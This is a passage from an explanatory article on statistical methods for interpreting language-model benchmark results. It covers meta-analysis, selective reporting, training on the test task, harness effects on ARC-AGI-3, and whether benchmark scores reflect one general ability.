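A random-effects model offers some protection against bad standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard errors in the invented table were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the common-effect interval would double, to between 0.09 and 0.41. The random-effects interval wouldn't change, because it depends on the total scatter of the six results,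 however much of it is noise. But I² would fall from 91% to 63% and t² from 0.097 to 0.067, so some of what looked like a difference in strengths would have been sampling error.

### Partial pooling

Someone who cares about translation has two pieces of evidence, the translation result itself and the new model's results on everything else. Ignoring the other five benchmarks wastes information, and using the overall average ignores the test that matters most. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two. The weight on the benchmark's own result is:

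W = t² / (t² + SE²)

In the invented table, W is 0.097/0.107, or 0.91. The best estimate for translation is therefore 0.91 × (−0.2) + 0.09 × 0.25, or −0.16. The other results move the estimate only slightly from −0.2, because the test is precise and the model's leads vary a lot between benchmarks.

Suppose the translation test had been much smaller, with a standard error of 0.5. With the same average and the same t², W would be 0.28 and the estimate would become +0.12. Although the new model lost the test, the best guess would be that it translates slightly better than the old one. Adjusting only the losses this way would be making excuses for bad results, but the same formula also reduces a lucky win of +0.6 on a small test to +0.35.

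The weight depends on both t² and the size of the test. If a model's leads were nearly equal on every test, t² would be close to zero, and even a fairly large test would have little influence on the estimate of the model's lead on that test. Partial pooling also assumes that, before seeing the result, the analyst had no reason to expect this benchmark to differ from the rest. If the developer had announced that it removed most foreign-language text from the training data, the average lead on the other five tests would be a poor predictor of the lead on translation.

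### Adding time or computing power

A trend needs more than the two models in the table. With scores from several, an analyst can fit a regression in which each benchmark has its own slope:

log-odds score = a_i + (b + b_i) × x + e

Here x is the model's release date or the logarithm of its computing power, and a_i reflects how easy benchmark i is. The average slope is b, and b_i is how much faster or slower than average scores on benchmark i rise. Sampling error and each model's particular strengths go into e. The analyst treats the b_i as draws from a distribution and estimates its variance, just as t² measures the variance of the leads. Partial pooling then applies to slopes too, so a new benchmark with scores from only three models gets a slope close to the average until more results arrive.

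A steady trend like this can easily produce a table like the invented one. Suppose scores rise by an average of 1.0 in log-odds a year, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between benchmarks, and that any two models also differ in their strengths by the 0.31 in the table. A model released three months after its rival would lead by 0.25 on average but still be truly behind on about 22% of benchmarks. A model released a full year later would be behind on about 1%. Losses to a recent rival are therefore much weaker evidence of a slowdown than losses to a model from a year ago.

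The same table would also fit a slower trend combined with an unusually good new model. Six benchmarks are also too few to explain why slopes differ. Deeks and colleagues advise having at least ten studies for each characteristic included in a regression, so this table can't show whether, say, scores on programming tests improve faster than scores on language tests.

### Meta-analyses of language models

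Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, applied the DerSimonian and Laird method, treating each task as a study. They compared GPT-5.2's answers without solved examples to its answers with ten. The 60 tasks were kinds of scientific problem, 12 from each of five sciences, and each had 50 versions with different numbers.

The examples lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points over all 60 tasks, but their effect differed by science. The random-effects average was −12.8 points in economics (interval −19.0 to −6.6) and +13.1 in geoscience (interval 1.0 to 25.2). The effect also varied among tasks within each science, with an I² of 91% in economics and 95% in geoscience. Three other models also did worse in economics and better in geoscience with the examples, so the contrast between the two sciences is probably real.

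In chemistry, treating each task as a separate study changes whether the drop is significant. A test on all 600 pairs of answers found a significant drop of 6.2 points (p = 0.007). The random-effects average over the 12 tasks was a drop of 5.3 points, which was not significant (p = 0.24, I² = 95%) because the changes on single tasks ranged from −56 to +66 points. There is good evidence that examples hurt on those 12 tasks taken together, but not that they would hurt on chemistry problems in general.

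The economics results also show a weakness of the method. A bell curve with the reported average and I² implies that examples would help on roughly a tenth of economics tasks, but they helped on none of the 12. On seven, the model already scored 100% without examples, so its score could only stay level or fall. Effects measured in percentage points near a ceiling have a lopsided distribution, which the random-effects model doesn't allow for. Using log-odds would not have solved the problem for those seven tasks, since a score of 100% has infinite log-odds.

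Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, fitted a single statistical model to the scores of seven open language models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. On tests of understanding and knowledge, 66.7% of the variation came from some language models being better than others overall. On reasoning tests, the largest share, 46.3%, came from particular models doing well or badly on particular benchmarks. They conclude that a single average for multilingual reasoning is misleading. They also used varying slopes, which let the relationship between score and the number of tokens needed per word differ for each language model.

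The choice of tests may partly explain the contrast. Five of the nine understanding benchmarks are versions of MMLU, so it isn't surprising that the same models led on most of them. The reasoning group combined mathematics problems, where the model writes out a solution, with multiple-choice questions about common sense.

*A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs, 2025) helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of who tested it. It pools 195 accuracy figures from 20 studies of an older kind of system, programs that classify Twitter messages as positive or negative. Because results from the same study tend to resemble each other, it uses a three-level model that accounts for sampling error, differences within studies and differences between studies. The average accuracy was 80%. About 71% of the variation not due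 to sampling error lay between studies and 29% lay within them, where researchers had tried different algorithms and settings on similar data.

Knowing which research group reported a score was thus more informative than knowing which method the group had used. This was partly because the studies used different tasks, some with two categories and some with more. Language model benchmarks are more standardised, but scores from two laboratories can still differ because of prompts and settings. A meta-analysis would count those differences as differences in ability.

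### Where benchmarks differ from trials

A random-effects average describes a wider population of studies, but that population is hard to define for benchmarks. Miller's assumption that questions come from a larger set is reasonable for a test whose makers could have written more questions of the same sort. A similar assumption about the benchmarks themselves is harder to justify, because people build them to be hard for current models, easy to mark and relevant to whatever researchers care about that year. Jang and colleagues chose textbook problems deliberately and acknowledge that their results may not carry over to messier scientific work. A prediction interval from six exam-like tests applies to a seventh exam-like test but not to a month of office work, however wide the interval is.

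The comparison also has to be the same in every row. The Cochrane handbook warns against combining trials that used different kinds of control, and a state-of-the-art column has the same problem because the rival system can change from row to row. Averaging GPT-3's margins across those rows would not give its lead or deficit against any actual system. Meta-analysis suits a table that compares the same two models throughout, provided that nobody left out unfavorable results.

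Benchmarks also overlap. McKenzie and Brennan advise that each independent study should contribute only one result. If the programming and mathematics tests in the invented table were two versions of one test, replacing them with a single lead of 0.55 would lower the overall average from 0.25 to 0.19. A three-level model, like the one Rohde and colleagues used, can account for overlap when the analyst knows which results belong together. This is harder when the tests only require the same skills, because the right grouping is then in dispute.

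There are usually few benchmarks to compare. Six are enough to show that the new model's lead varies, but too few to estimate precisely how much. The 95% interval for t, the standard deviation of the true leads, runs from 0.18 to 0.80. If the average lead is held at 0.25, the new model would be ahead on about 92% of similar benchmarks when t is 0.18 and about 62% when t is 0.80.

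## What can make the table itself misleading?

Meta-analysis assumes that nobody chose the benchmarks based on their results and that testers treated every model alike. Developers' own tables often violate both assumptions. Longer tests and better averages reduce sampling error, but they can't correct for omitted benchmarks or for one model's extra preparation for a test.

### Missing rows

A developer runs a new model on many benchmarks and chooses which scores to announce after seeing them. Even if every published score is accurate, their average can be far from the average across all the benchmarks run. This resembles publication bias in medicine, where trials with favourable results are more likely to be published.

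Suppose a new model is no better than the old one on average, but its true leads vary as much as those in the invented table of six benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.31 in log-odds. Each test has a standard error of 0.1. The developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the ten best results. Those ten leads would average about 0.25, the same as in the invented table. Removing all sampling error with longer tests would lower that average only to 0.24, because the leads are mostly real. On the ten unpublished benchmarks, the model would trail by the same amount on average.

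The table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge benchmark selection. Excluding safety tests, the table has 34 rows, 26 of which include a model from another company. Astra beat all the outside models on 20 of those rows, tied on one and lost on five. Two of the losses were on indices from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester that chose the component benchmarks itself. Astra scored 61.2 on the general index against 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and 67.0 on the coding index against 68.1 for Claude Opus 5.

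Selection would produce that pattern, but two indices are little evidence, and they may reward different skills. OpenAI did publish both losses. Still, the Fable 5.1 column is blank in 18 of the 34 rows, though the footnotes explain some of the blanks. At least five of the benchmarks are internal to OpenAI, and a reader can't tell how many other benchmarks it ran.

Medical reviewers use a funnel plot to look for missing trials. It charts each trial's effect against its precision. Large trials cluster near the average and small ones scatter to both sides, so the points form a funnel. If researchers left small, disappointing trials unpublished, one corner of the funnel will be empty.

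A funnel plot is a weak check on benchmark tables. It works in medicine because small trials with poor results are the most likely to go unpublished, whereas a developer can leave out a bad result on 5,000 questions as easily as one on 100. In the invented table, the true leads vary three times as much as the sampling error, so even a complete set of benchmarks would hardly form a funnel. The plot can also be lopsided when nothing has been left out, because tests with few questions often consist of long, difficult tasks, and new models may gain most on those.

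The better remedy is for a developer to name the benchmarks before seeing any results and publish them all, or to leave the choice to an outside tester with a fixed list. If the developer does neither, a reader can at least check whether the benchmarks from its previous announcement are still in the table.

Developers can also test several versions of a model and report only the best result. The website Chatbot Arena rates models using people's votes between two anonymous answers. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good, their highest rating would on average be about two standard errors too high.

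### The highest of many scores

As in the coin-tossing contest, a state-of-the-art column has the same bias, though nobody needs to intend it. Suppose ten rival models would all get 80% right in the long run, and each takes a test of 400 questions. Each score has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent:

expected highest score = 80 + 1.54 × 2 = 83.1

The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A new model as good as the others has a 1 in 11 chance of setting the record on a benchmark. Over six such benchmarks, it would set no record 56% of the time. A model truly three points better than every rival would have about a 50% chance of beating the record on any one test.

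Longer tests would shrink this overstatement, but they wouldn't remove the differences in strengths between models that are equally good overall. If one model's lead over another varies by 0.31 between benchmarks, each model's own strengths vary by about 0.22, and the best of ten equally good models would be 0.34 above their common level, which turns 80% into about 85%. The record holder really is that good on that test, but its score overstates its general ability, and another model will probably hold the next record.

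The same selection can happen within a single model's results. OpenAI's table gives each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists Astra's results at six levels. With one set-up they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged 98.3%. The highest score came from the third-highest level of effort, so some of its margin over the other levels was probably luck. Reporting that score gave Astra 1.6 points more than its average and 1.3 more than its result at maximum effort.

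A reader can avoid most of this by picking one rival model in advance and comparing the new model with it on every row. When a record matters, testers can also rerun the record holder on new questions.

### Practice for the test

Almost everyone agrees that developers shouldn't train a model on the questions in a test, but training it on the same kind of question is more debatable. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task and don't regard it as cheating. Some developers do this by mixing question-and-answer examples into the pre-training text, and others by choosing the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores.

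The researchers tested 56 open models, none of which had been through a separate fine-tuning stage according to its developer. They split them at November 2023, about when technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this formula:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in pre-training, and c is the point at which scores start to rise. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and refitted the formula. The material was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 worked examples for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

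As a check, they also took the older models alone and gave some copies this practice first, to see whether that would create a similar gap. All figures are in percentage points:

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same lead after equal practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Practised older models' lead over unpractised ones | 8.6 | 22.3 |
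| The same lead after further practice for both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After the adjustment, the newer models' lead almost vanished, and what remained was not statistically significant. Some model families that had looked clearly better than others for their computing power no longer did. Newer models still scored modestly higher for a given training budget.

Memorised questions probably don't explain the gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag when they were scored by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they do on MMLU. The questions were the same, so the newer models seem to have been better at the multiple-choice format.

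The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because practice on 600,000 worked examples may teach a model some mathematics. The newer models' lead could then have been real mathematical skill, which the older models acquired through practice. That is less plausible for MMLU, because questions from other tests can't teach much law or medicine. The study holds computing power fixed, so it isn't evidence against gains from larger training runs. People who use a model without training it further do benefit from its extra practice if their work resembles the test.

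Equal fine-tuning is a good remedy when the weights are public, but outsiders usually can't apply it to the leading commercial models. The nearest substitute is a new test. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the old flaws in training, so it built a version from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may just be harder to exploit, so the drops don't measure how much the models had memorised. Astra still led on the new version, which is reassuring, but new questions can't correct for practice at that type of question.

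### Two ways to run ARC-AGI-3

The fourth problem is the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. To get 100%, it must finish every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

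ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, now runs models in two ways. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter uses the developer's memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarize long histories.

For November's two leading models, the choice reverses the result:

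| Set-up | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider adapter | 100% | 97.7% | +2.3 |
| Standard harness | 70.3% | 79% or 81.2% | −8.7 or −10.9 |

For Fable 5.2 on the standard harness, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79% and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%, but Fable leads with either figure. The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't label the set-up. That score almost certainly used the adapter, since it is so far above the other two. Comparing Astra's adapted score with Fable's standard one would give Astra a lead of about 20 points, which neither set-up supports.

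OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra made that kind of comparison, putting 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote explained that Astra had used a different harness. Opus 5 was also at a disadvantage because, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was time to test it at only one effort level, which wasn't the maximum.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored only 62.7% on the standard harness. But the headline goes too far, because 55 of the 92 points between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% remain when both models use that harness. The other 37 come from changing Astra's set-up.

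The case for the adapter is that people use models with these features switched on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when Sol was tested that July, the official harness discarded its private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support it. At maximum effort, the adapter also cut the cost of the run by a third.

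ARC Prize argues that the standard harness compares companies more fairly because it gives every model the same interface. It also argues that a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. On that view, Astra's lower score reveals a real weakness. Another advantage is that the standard harness still separates the leading models, while the adapter puts them all close to 100%.

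An identical interface may still suit some models better than others. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage by using an older type of connection. Moving from the adapter to the standard harness lowers the score of Fable 5.2 by 16 to 19 points, GPT-6.2 Astra by 30, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 48. These numbers can't show whether Claude models are better at taking notes or whether the interface suits them better.

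Other software can raise scores much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, up from 13.3% with the official harness. The researchers used more reasoning effort to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher result. This can only raise the total, but luck can't account for most of an 82-point gain.

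The adapted score is the better guide for someone choosing a product, if they will use the same features. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under common conditions, although it too measures a model together with some software. ARC Prize now publishes both and labels them on its leaderboard. A reader who finds only one score for each model should check that the scores come from the same set-up before concluding that one model is better.

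### Which errors distort the slope?

An error that stays constant over time raises every score by the same amount, so it does not change the slope. But training on the test task became more common from late 2023, which made progress on MMLU and GSM8K look faster than the underlying improvement.

A change of set-up partway through a series also distorts the slope, and on ARC-AGI-3 it did so in both directions. ARC Prize's dated list of results puts OpenAI's best model at 7.78% in July and 99.95% in September, but the September score used an adapted harness. The score on the standard harness was 62.7%, so the change exaggerated the summer's progress. It then hid progress in the autumn, because OpenAI's best adapted score could rise by at most 0.05 points, while its best standard score rose by 7.6 points by November.

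Taking the highest of many scores mostly affects the level of the record, but the record also rises slowly as more models enter, even if none of them is better. In the example with 400 questions, going from ten equally good models to 100 would raise the expected record from 83.1% to 85.0%.

Selective reporting distorts the slope when people add up the gains that developers announce. Suppose a company releases four models in a row with no real improvement on average, and each time publishes only the 10 best of 20 comparisons with the previous model. Each announcement would show an average lead of about 0.25 in log-odds. Adding the four leads would give an apparent gain of 1.0, enough to raise a score from 50% to 73%.

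## Do benchmarks measure one general ability or several?

Even a complete table with the same set-up in every row will usually show a new model winning some tests and losing others. How much the losses matter depends on what the tests measure. If they are all noisy measurements of one ability, a loss is mostly noise and the average contains nearly all the information. If they measure several separate abilities, a model can improve at some without improving at others, and the average will hide the difference.

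### Components and factors

Researchers study this question with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They can take two columns, such as mathematics and programming, rescale them to have the same spread, and plot each model as a dot, with its mathematics score on the horizontal axis and its programming score on the vertical axis. If models that are good at one tend to be good at the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards.

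Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the dots are most spread out. Here that direction runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on it is in effect the sum of its two scores. The second component is at right angles to the first and amounts to the difference between the scores, so it separates models that lean towards mathematics from models that lean towards programming. If the correlation between the two benchmarks is r:

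first component's share of the variation = (1 + r)/2

second component's share = (1 − r)/2

If two benchmarks have a correlation of r = 0.8, the first principal component explains 90% of the variance in their standardized scores and the second explains 10%. With r = 0, the first component still explains 50%, so a large share is hard to interpret without knowing what share unrelated benchmarks would give. For k benchmarks that all correlate equally with each other, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k. A share of 50% therefore means a correlation of zero if there are two benchmarks, but about 0.45 if there are twelve.

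Factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about where the scores come from:

score on benchmark i = loading_i × g + specific part_i

Here g is the general factor, the loading is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and the specific part covers both noise and any skill that only this benchmark needs. Two benchmarks with equal loadings of 0.8 would correlate at 0.64. The general factor would then explain 64% of the variation in each, while the first principal component would explain 82%, because a component also absorbs some of the specific parts. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) suspects that components carry over less well to new benchmarks for this reason, and that the first component is partly a proxy for model size.

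### One large dimension and a small second one

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto made an influential case for a single dominant dimension. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 open models from 21 families, all without post-training. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

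Their larger aim was to study scaling without training any models. An observational scaling law has two steps:

capability = θ × log₁₀ C + ν

log-odds of success on a harder task = β × capability + α

C is the computing power used in training. Each model family has its own θ and ν, but all families share β and α. Within each family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Ten times more computing power raised it by 0.52 for Llama 2 models but by only 0.13 for OPT models, an older family. Ruan and colleagues used the shared second step to predict GPT-4's results on tests of multi-step computer tasks from weaker models alone.

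A single dimension still accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores among current models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Across the 96 entries with every score, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. It was also the only component to exceed what random data of the same shape would produce, a test known as parallel analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor with 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Its data came from the same leaderboard, so it doesn't independently confirm Zhu's result. The paper also interprets its finding partly as a weakness of current tests, many of which measure the same thing.

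Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of benchmarks and found that the first component explained less of the variation, about half. Every benchmark had a positive weight on it, and the largest weights were close together. A second component was borderline under parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. This component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

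Many cells in the table were empty, and Epoch AI filled them with scores from the five most similar models. This could make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found something similar in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Two dimensions predicted hidden scores better than one or three. The first was again general capability, and four of the five models at the top of the second were Claude models. Hard mathematics was again at the opposite end of the second dimension. Web search tests were there too, which doesn't fit Epoch AI's description of a Claude model as good at agentic tasks. The benchmarks at the Claude end also tend to be older, so this dimension may partly separate old tests from new ones.

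When half of a model's scores were hidden, the method predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. That is accurate enough to roughly estimate a model's score on a test. But leading models often differ by less than 4.6 points, so the predictions may well rank them in the wrong order.

A dominant general factor is compatible with mixed results. Suppose it accounts for 80% of the variation on each of twelve benchmarks, and the remaining 20% is independent across benchmarks. Two models with the same general ability would still typically differ by 0.63 standard deviations on any one test, or about 9 points if scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across models. A model that leads by half a standard deviation in general ability would have about a 76% chance of scoring higher on each test, so it would lose about three of the twelve.

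### Why old and weak models make the general factor look stronger

Most of these tables include models from several years. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks are correlated even if the skills they test are unrelated.

Suppose scores on two tests both rise by 10 points a year, and each model's scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently on the two tests. Among models spread evenly over six years, the trend adds a variance of 10² × 6²/12 = 300 to each test, compared with 100 from the scatter. The correlation between the tests is therefore 300/400, or 0.75, and the first principal component accounts for 88% of the variance. Among models released within a single year, with the same trend and scatter, the correlation is only 0.08 and the first component accounts for 54%, because the trend adds much less variance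 over the shorter period.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured this effect in 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variation before Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, and 77% after. All ten pairs of benchmarks remained positively correlated, so time explains some of the general factor but far from all of it. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 entries, the 95% interval for that change runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

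Whether to adjust for release date depends on the purpose. Release date is a proxy for better data, larger models and new training methods, so adjusting for it removes real progress, which an estimate of the rate of progress should include. The adjustment is useful for choosing between two models released in the same month, because the part of the general factor that only separates 2026 models from 2023 ones doesn't help with that choice.

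Krakauer also divided the models into periods and ran a separate analysis for each, which keeps the time trend small. These results are for four benchmarks, MMLU, MATH, GSM8K and HumanEval:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
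| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer reads the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models were becoming more specialised, particularly once reasoning models arrived. But the 64% figure is weak evidence for this. With only four models, even four unrelated tests would typically produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variation, because it is easy to find a direction that fits so few points. Krakauer acknowledges that the second dimension in this period is only descriptive.

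The earlier part of the fall has better support. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Reasoning models can't have caused this drop, because the first ones came later. Krakauer suggests that developers had begun to specialise, for instance by fine-tuning models for code. Scores may also have been nearing the maximum, which would make noise a larger part of the differences between models. Parallel analysis didn't confirm a second component in any period with enough models to test.

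Mixing weak models with strong ones has the same effect as mixing years. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) uses a measure called effective dimensions, which ranges from 1, when a single component holds all the variation, to the number of benchmarks, when every component holds the same amount. The measure was 1.78 for 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 3.94 for the top tenth of those models. Part of that rise is automatic, since choosing models with similar averages removes most of the variation in general ability. The rise is still relevant to most arguments about new releases, which compare models near the top. But on a more varied set of 31 benchmarks, the measure fell from 7.12 to 5.71 when Wang kept only the stronger models.

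### Do extra dimensions help predict scores?

Another way to count abilities is to check whether several numbers per model predict an unseen benchmark better than one number does. Zhu held out each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically significant, and three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better. However, the improvement depended on linear prediction methods, since methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, did better with the single average.

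In September 2026, other researchers extended Epoch AI's one-dimensional index to four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark can draw on all four in different proportions. When they hid one score at a time, the four-axis version gave the hidden scores a much higher total log-probability than the one-axis version (a difference of about 1,000 ± 33).

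The axes are less reliable than that margin suggests. Only 6% of the table was filled in, about six scores per model, and repeated runs with no further assumptions produced different sets of axes. To get consistent results, the researchers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that each release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. The second assumption makes the index a poor test of whether all four abilities are rising. The analysis also included groups of people, who find many puzzles easy and graduate science very hard, while many models show the reverse. A single axis can't represent both patterns, so some of the four-axis version's advantage may come from differences between people and models rather than among models.

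In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues (the ADeLe Team) object to using factor analysis to identify abilities. Factor analysis can only detect abilities that differ between the models tested. If every model can do something, or none can, the scores don't vary and no factor appears. The number of factors also depends on the choice of models and benchmarks, which the team says is partly why earlier studies found one, two or three. They see this as a worse problem for AI than for psychology, because human abilities are fairly stable and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests.

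Their alternative is to define 18 abilities in advance, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and rate how much of each a question demands. A model's profile then shows how its success rate falls as the demands rise. For 15 models, predictions from these profiles of which questions the model would get right on unfamiliar tasks scored 0.73 to 0.85, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

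The objection is correct about what a factor is. A general factor that explains 80% of the variation describes differences among existing models on existing tests, and it doesn't show that models are 80% of the way to having one ability. But defining 18 abilities doesn't show that they vary separately. If a model that is better at one is nearly always better at the other 17, a single number will still rank models well. The ADeLe Team also thinks it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three abilities and that they have a jagged profile of strengths and weaknesses. The example of the twelve benchmarks shows that these claims are compatible, because the 20% of variation that the general factor doesn't explain is enough to produce a jagged profile.

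### Is the slope steadier for the general factor?

The studies so far mostly concern differences in level. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, also studied slopes, using over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and their answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, including one in which every benchmark measures a separate ability and one in which a single ability explains everything. They preferred a general-plus-specific structure, which statisticians call a bifactor model:

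probability of a right answer = S(a × g + c × s − d)

S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, g is the model's general ability, s is its ability specific to that benchmark, and d is the question's difficulty. a and c measure how much the question depends on g and s, respectively. If a question has a = 1, c = 0.5 and d = 0, a model with g = 1 and s = −1 has a 62% chance of getting it right, and so does a model with g = 0 and s = 1. Models with quite different mixtures of general and specific ability can therefore get equal scores on a benchmark.

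The bifactor structure fitted better than simpler ones, but not especially well. It scored 0.80 on a common fit index where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual standard, compared with 0.70 for a single general ability and 0.31 for six unrelated abilities. All six structures underestimated how closely the benchmarks were related. Bifactor models also tend to exaggerate the general factor in data on people, and nobody has checked whether they do so for language models.

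To measure whether extra size helps everywhere by about the same amount, Hardy and colleagues let the slope vary, as in the regression with a slope for each benchmark, but also across contributors, network designs and kinds of post-training. They define slope reliability as:

R = β² / (β² + σ²)

β is the average gain in score from ten times more parameters, and σ² is the total variance of the slope across all those groupings. R is close to 1 if the slope is nearly the same everywhere, and 0.5 if its standard deviation is as large as its average. For raw benchmark scores, R was 0.53. If the slopes follow a bell curve, larger models would do worse in about one setting in seven.

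For the general factor, R was 0.97, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 18% of the slope. This is how the general and specific abilities changed with size:

| Ability | Gain from ten times more parameters | Slope reliability |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Specific to MATH (hardest level) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Specific to GPQA (graduate science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
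| Specific to MuSR (multi-step stories) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Specific to BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Specific to IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Larger models are better at graduate science because their general ability is higher. The near-zero slope for GPQA means only that extra size adds little beyond that. Only MMLU-Pro shows a large additional gain, presumably because larger models can store more facts.

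The contrast between 0.53 and 0.97 is less dramatic than it looks, and Hardy and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't directly interchangeable. The 0.53 figure counts differences between benchmarks as instability, which can't arise for a single general factor. In their breakdown, groupings that involve the benchmark make up 53% of the slope's variance, and removing all of these would raise the reliability of raw scores from 0.53 to about 0.70. Part of the remaining gap arises because σ² for the general factor measures something different, namely the variation between repeated samples of questions after adjusting for post-training and for who submitted the model.

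The result still favours the general factor over any single benchmark for judging a trajectory. A reader who saw only IFEval could conclude that size hardly matters beyond general ability, while one who saw only MMLU-Pro would expect unusually large gains. Neither slope would be a good guide to the other tests. But the study measures change across model sizes, not over time, and it covers only open models submitted to one leaderboard by March 2025, many of them modified copies of the same few originals, so it can't show that the leading commercial models of late 2026 are improving at a steady rate.

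The general factor is also much more useful for ranking models broadly than for identifying the best models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by general ability, their ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. Yet only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% of their ranking.

### Deep or contingent?

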